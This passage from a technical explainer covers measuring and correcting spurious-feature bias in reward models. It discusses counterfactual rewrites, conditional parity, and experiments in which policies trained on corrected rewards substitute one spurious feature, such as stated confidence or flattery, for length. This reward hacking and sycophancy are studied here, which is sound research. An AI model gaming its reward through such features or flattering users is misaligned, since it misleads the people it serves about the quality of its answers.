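#### Rewrites that change too much

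For most features, researchers have to ask a language model to rewrite the response. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response in each pair to neutralize its formatting, wordiness or tone, then measures the change in the margin. If a margin of 1.2 falls to 0.3, the sensitivity is 0.9. If the margin falls below zero, the surface change has reversed the preference. When the method finds no valid rewrite, it sets the sensitivity to zero, so pairs it can't test look unbiased.

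Rewrites also tend to change more than the researcher asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's score from a reward model rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for an effect of the first letter.

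Their solution is to rewrite twice. If $y'$ is the rewrite without the feature and $y''$ is a rewrite of $y'$ that puts the feature back, the estimated effect is

$$r(x, y'') - r(x, y').$$

Both texts have been through GPT-4o, so both are free of typos. In the example, the second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the difference is zero, which is correct. Across all the reviews, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos were added, while comparing originals with single rewrites gave increasingly wrong answers as the typos increased.

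With real reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length by rewriting responses twice than by comparing the average scores of long and short responses. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of the simpler comparison. But their proof assumes that the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions and that these changes affect the score independently of the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length, since a language model will probably add details when it lengthens a text and drop them when it shortens one. Rewriting twice doesn't cancel that difference, so the estimate would still mix the effects of length and content.

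Conversely, rewriting a response to improve its quality can also change features such as length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) therefore also trains on pairs in which both answers were written for an unrelated question, and labels these pairs as ties. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds the neurons whose activity most closely follows a feature and holds them at a fixed value while the model scores responses, so no rewriting is needed. However, neurons that follow length may also represent useful detail.

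In the coding case, the developer can't rewrite a program as an equally good poem, but can still vary features that are more common in one category. Suppose decorative headings raise a response's score by 0.25 without improving it, and that 90 percent of coding answers have them but only 10 percent of poems do. Headings then account for $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$ points of the gap, and that part of the gap is bias regardless of the experts' standards.

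### Step 5: Is there an accepted reason for the difference?

The expert ratings may have missed a legitimate reason for part of the remaining 0.4 points. Suppose the experts judged only craftsmanship, while the reward model also adds a point for following all of the user's instructions. If 80 percent of the coding answers follow them but only 50 percent of the poems do, this explains $0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$ points and leaves 0.1 unexplained. The developer can check this by comparing coding answers with poems separately among responses that followed all their instructions and among those that didn't, as conditional parity requires.

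The parts add up like this only if they don't overlap. If responses with headings also follow instructions more often, the developer has to estimate both effects together.

This step can easily explain away too much. Whether a response contains code would account for the entire gap even if the gap were bias, because it is nearly the same thing as the category. A good reason can also have the wrong weight. If the reward model gives a whole point for following instructions when that deserves only half a point, half of the explained gap is bias as well. The measurement may be biased too. If a language model decided which responses followed their instructions, it may have misjudged poems in the same way as the reward model.

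### Step 6: Does the correction improve the results?

Removing the bonus for headings is now a plausible correction, but it could still make things worse because a policy trained on the corrected scores will write different responses from the ones the developer tested.

Lamparth and colleagues study this problem for corrections that target one feature at a time. They start with a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length, stated confidence and flattery. With $R$ for the true quality of a response, feature $i$ is spurious if knowing it adds nothing to the expected quality once the prompt and the other features are known:

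$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}].$$

Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the list and on the test data. If completeness is on the list, length is spurious when longer answers are no better than equally complete short ones. If completeness isn't on the list, length may act as a proxy for it and count as relevant. The definition also requires that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which isn't always possible. For example, a five-word answer can't contain 20 exclamation marks.

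To classify a correction, they compare the policy that the original scores would produce with the policy that the corrected scores would produce.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

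Substitution means that a policy that can no longer earn reward through one feature, such as length, earns it through another, such as sounding confident. But under the definition a change in either direction counts, so a correction that made a policy less overconfident would also count as substitution if quality fell.

#### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every response.

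The proof uses three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model's score is their sum, and the correction removes length. The features are uncorrelated in the test set. The developer then trains one of four starting policies, which differ only in how the features are correlated in their responses.

A score gives the features weights $c$, and $\Sigma$ contains the features' variances and correlations under the starting policy. Under the best policy, the features then have averages $\Sigma c / \beta$. The correction changes the weights from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,1,1)$, so average confidence changes by $-\Sigma_{12}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$. The table uses $\beta = 1$.

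| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set, the scores and the correction are the same in every row, so any benchmark score is also the same. In the last row, the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better, so a reward for length was improving quality by accident.

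The theorem assumes single replies and a policy that reaches the exact optimum of the usual objective. It also assumes bell-shaped features and a score that is a simple sum, but only to make the calculation easy. More importantly, it assumes that the test responses come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy and the developer knows $\beta$, the developer can predict the outcome by weighting each response in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. This works badly when training favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces, because the sample will contain few of them.

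The theorem also shows only that such cases exist, and they may be rare. A test set may still give useful evidence, particularly if its responses resemble the policy's. But a developer can't infer from a benchmark score alone that a correction will work for every policy.

#### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also produced an unwanted side effect in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each version four times.

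| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row shows the probability that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

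It is less clear that the policy replaced length with confidence. Shorter answers may have left out reasoning or facts the model needed, and confidence may have risen as a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty in advance instead of estimating it from the reward model's bias. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do serious harm, but a smaller one might not.

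A length correction might also affect flattery. In 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length could therefore encourage flattery, although flattery did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

#### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues retested two published length corrections by using five reward models to choose the best of many answers, and the results were mixed. Huang and colleagues' calibration, which assumes that length and quality are unrelated, reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score across AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models gave longer answers lower scores after the correction, and in three of them length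 had a larger effect than before. In one case, accuracy on grade-school math fell by 3.6 points.

The same paper surveys 30 published works on correcting reward bias and finds that none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the decline appeared only in the retest. Another 12 measured the resulting policies and found better quality, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policies' quality at all.

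This standard is demanding, and a correction that doesn't meet it hasn't necessarily failed. A developer who mainly cares about quality may be satisfied with the 12 corrections that improved it, even if some other feature changed. The 13 corrections whose resulting policies were never measured are a bigger concern.

#### What evidence is enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring how true quality and each spurious feature on the list differ between policies trained with and without the correction. This is close to true by definition, since those differences define the outcomes. The hard part is measuring true quality, which requires correctness checks or judges who don't share the reward model's bias. The developer can also miss changes in features that aren't on the list.

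In practice, they recommend:

- choosing the best of many answers, or running a short round of reinforcement learning, with at least two different starting policies;
- reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as quality;
- reporting the spread of scores before and after, since a change in scale alone can change the policy;
- trying partial corrections if quality doesn't improve. If a weaker correction helps, the full one was too strong. If none helps, the feature probably carried useful information.

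Filtering needs a different check. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that the change in the average quality of the kept responses is

$$\text{share replaced} \times (\text{average quality of those added} - \text{average quality of those removed}).$$

Out of 454 places, centering the HelpSteer scores took between 29 and 102 from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, depending on the reward model.

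For the coding case, the developer should remove the bonus for headings, then train one policy on the original scores and another on the corrected scores. The developer should then compare the two policies' new programs with each other, and do the same for their new poems. Tests can check the programs, and poetry experts can judge the poems without knowing which policy wrote them. Nobody has to rate a poem against a program, so it doesn't matter whether the programmers were stricter than the poetry experts. If the programs improve and the poems get worse, the developer still has to decide how to weigh the gain against the loss.
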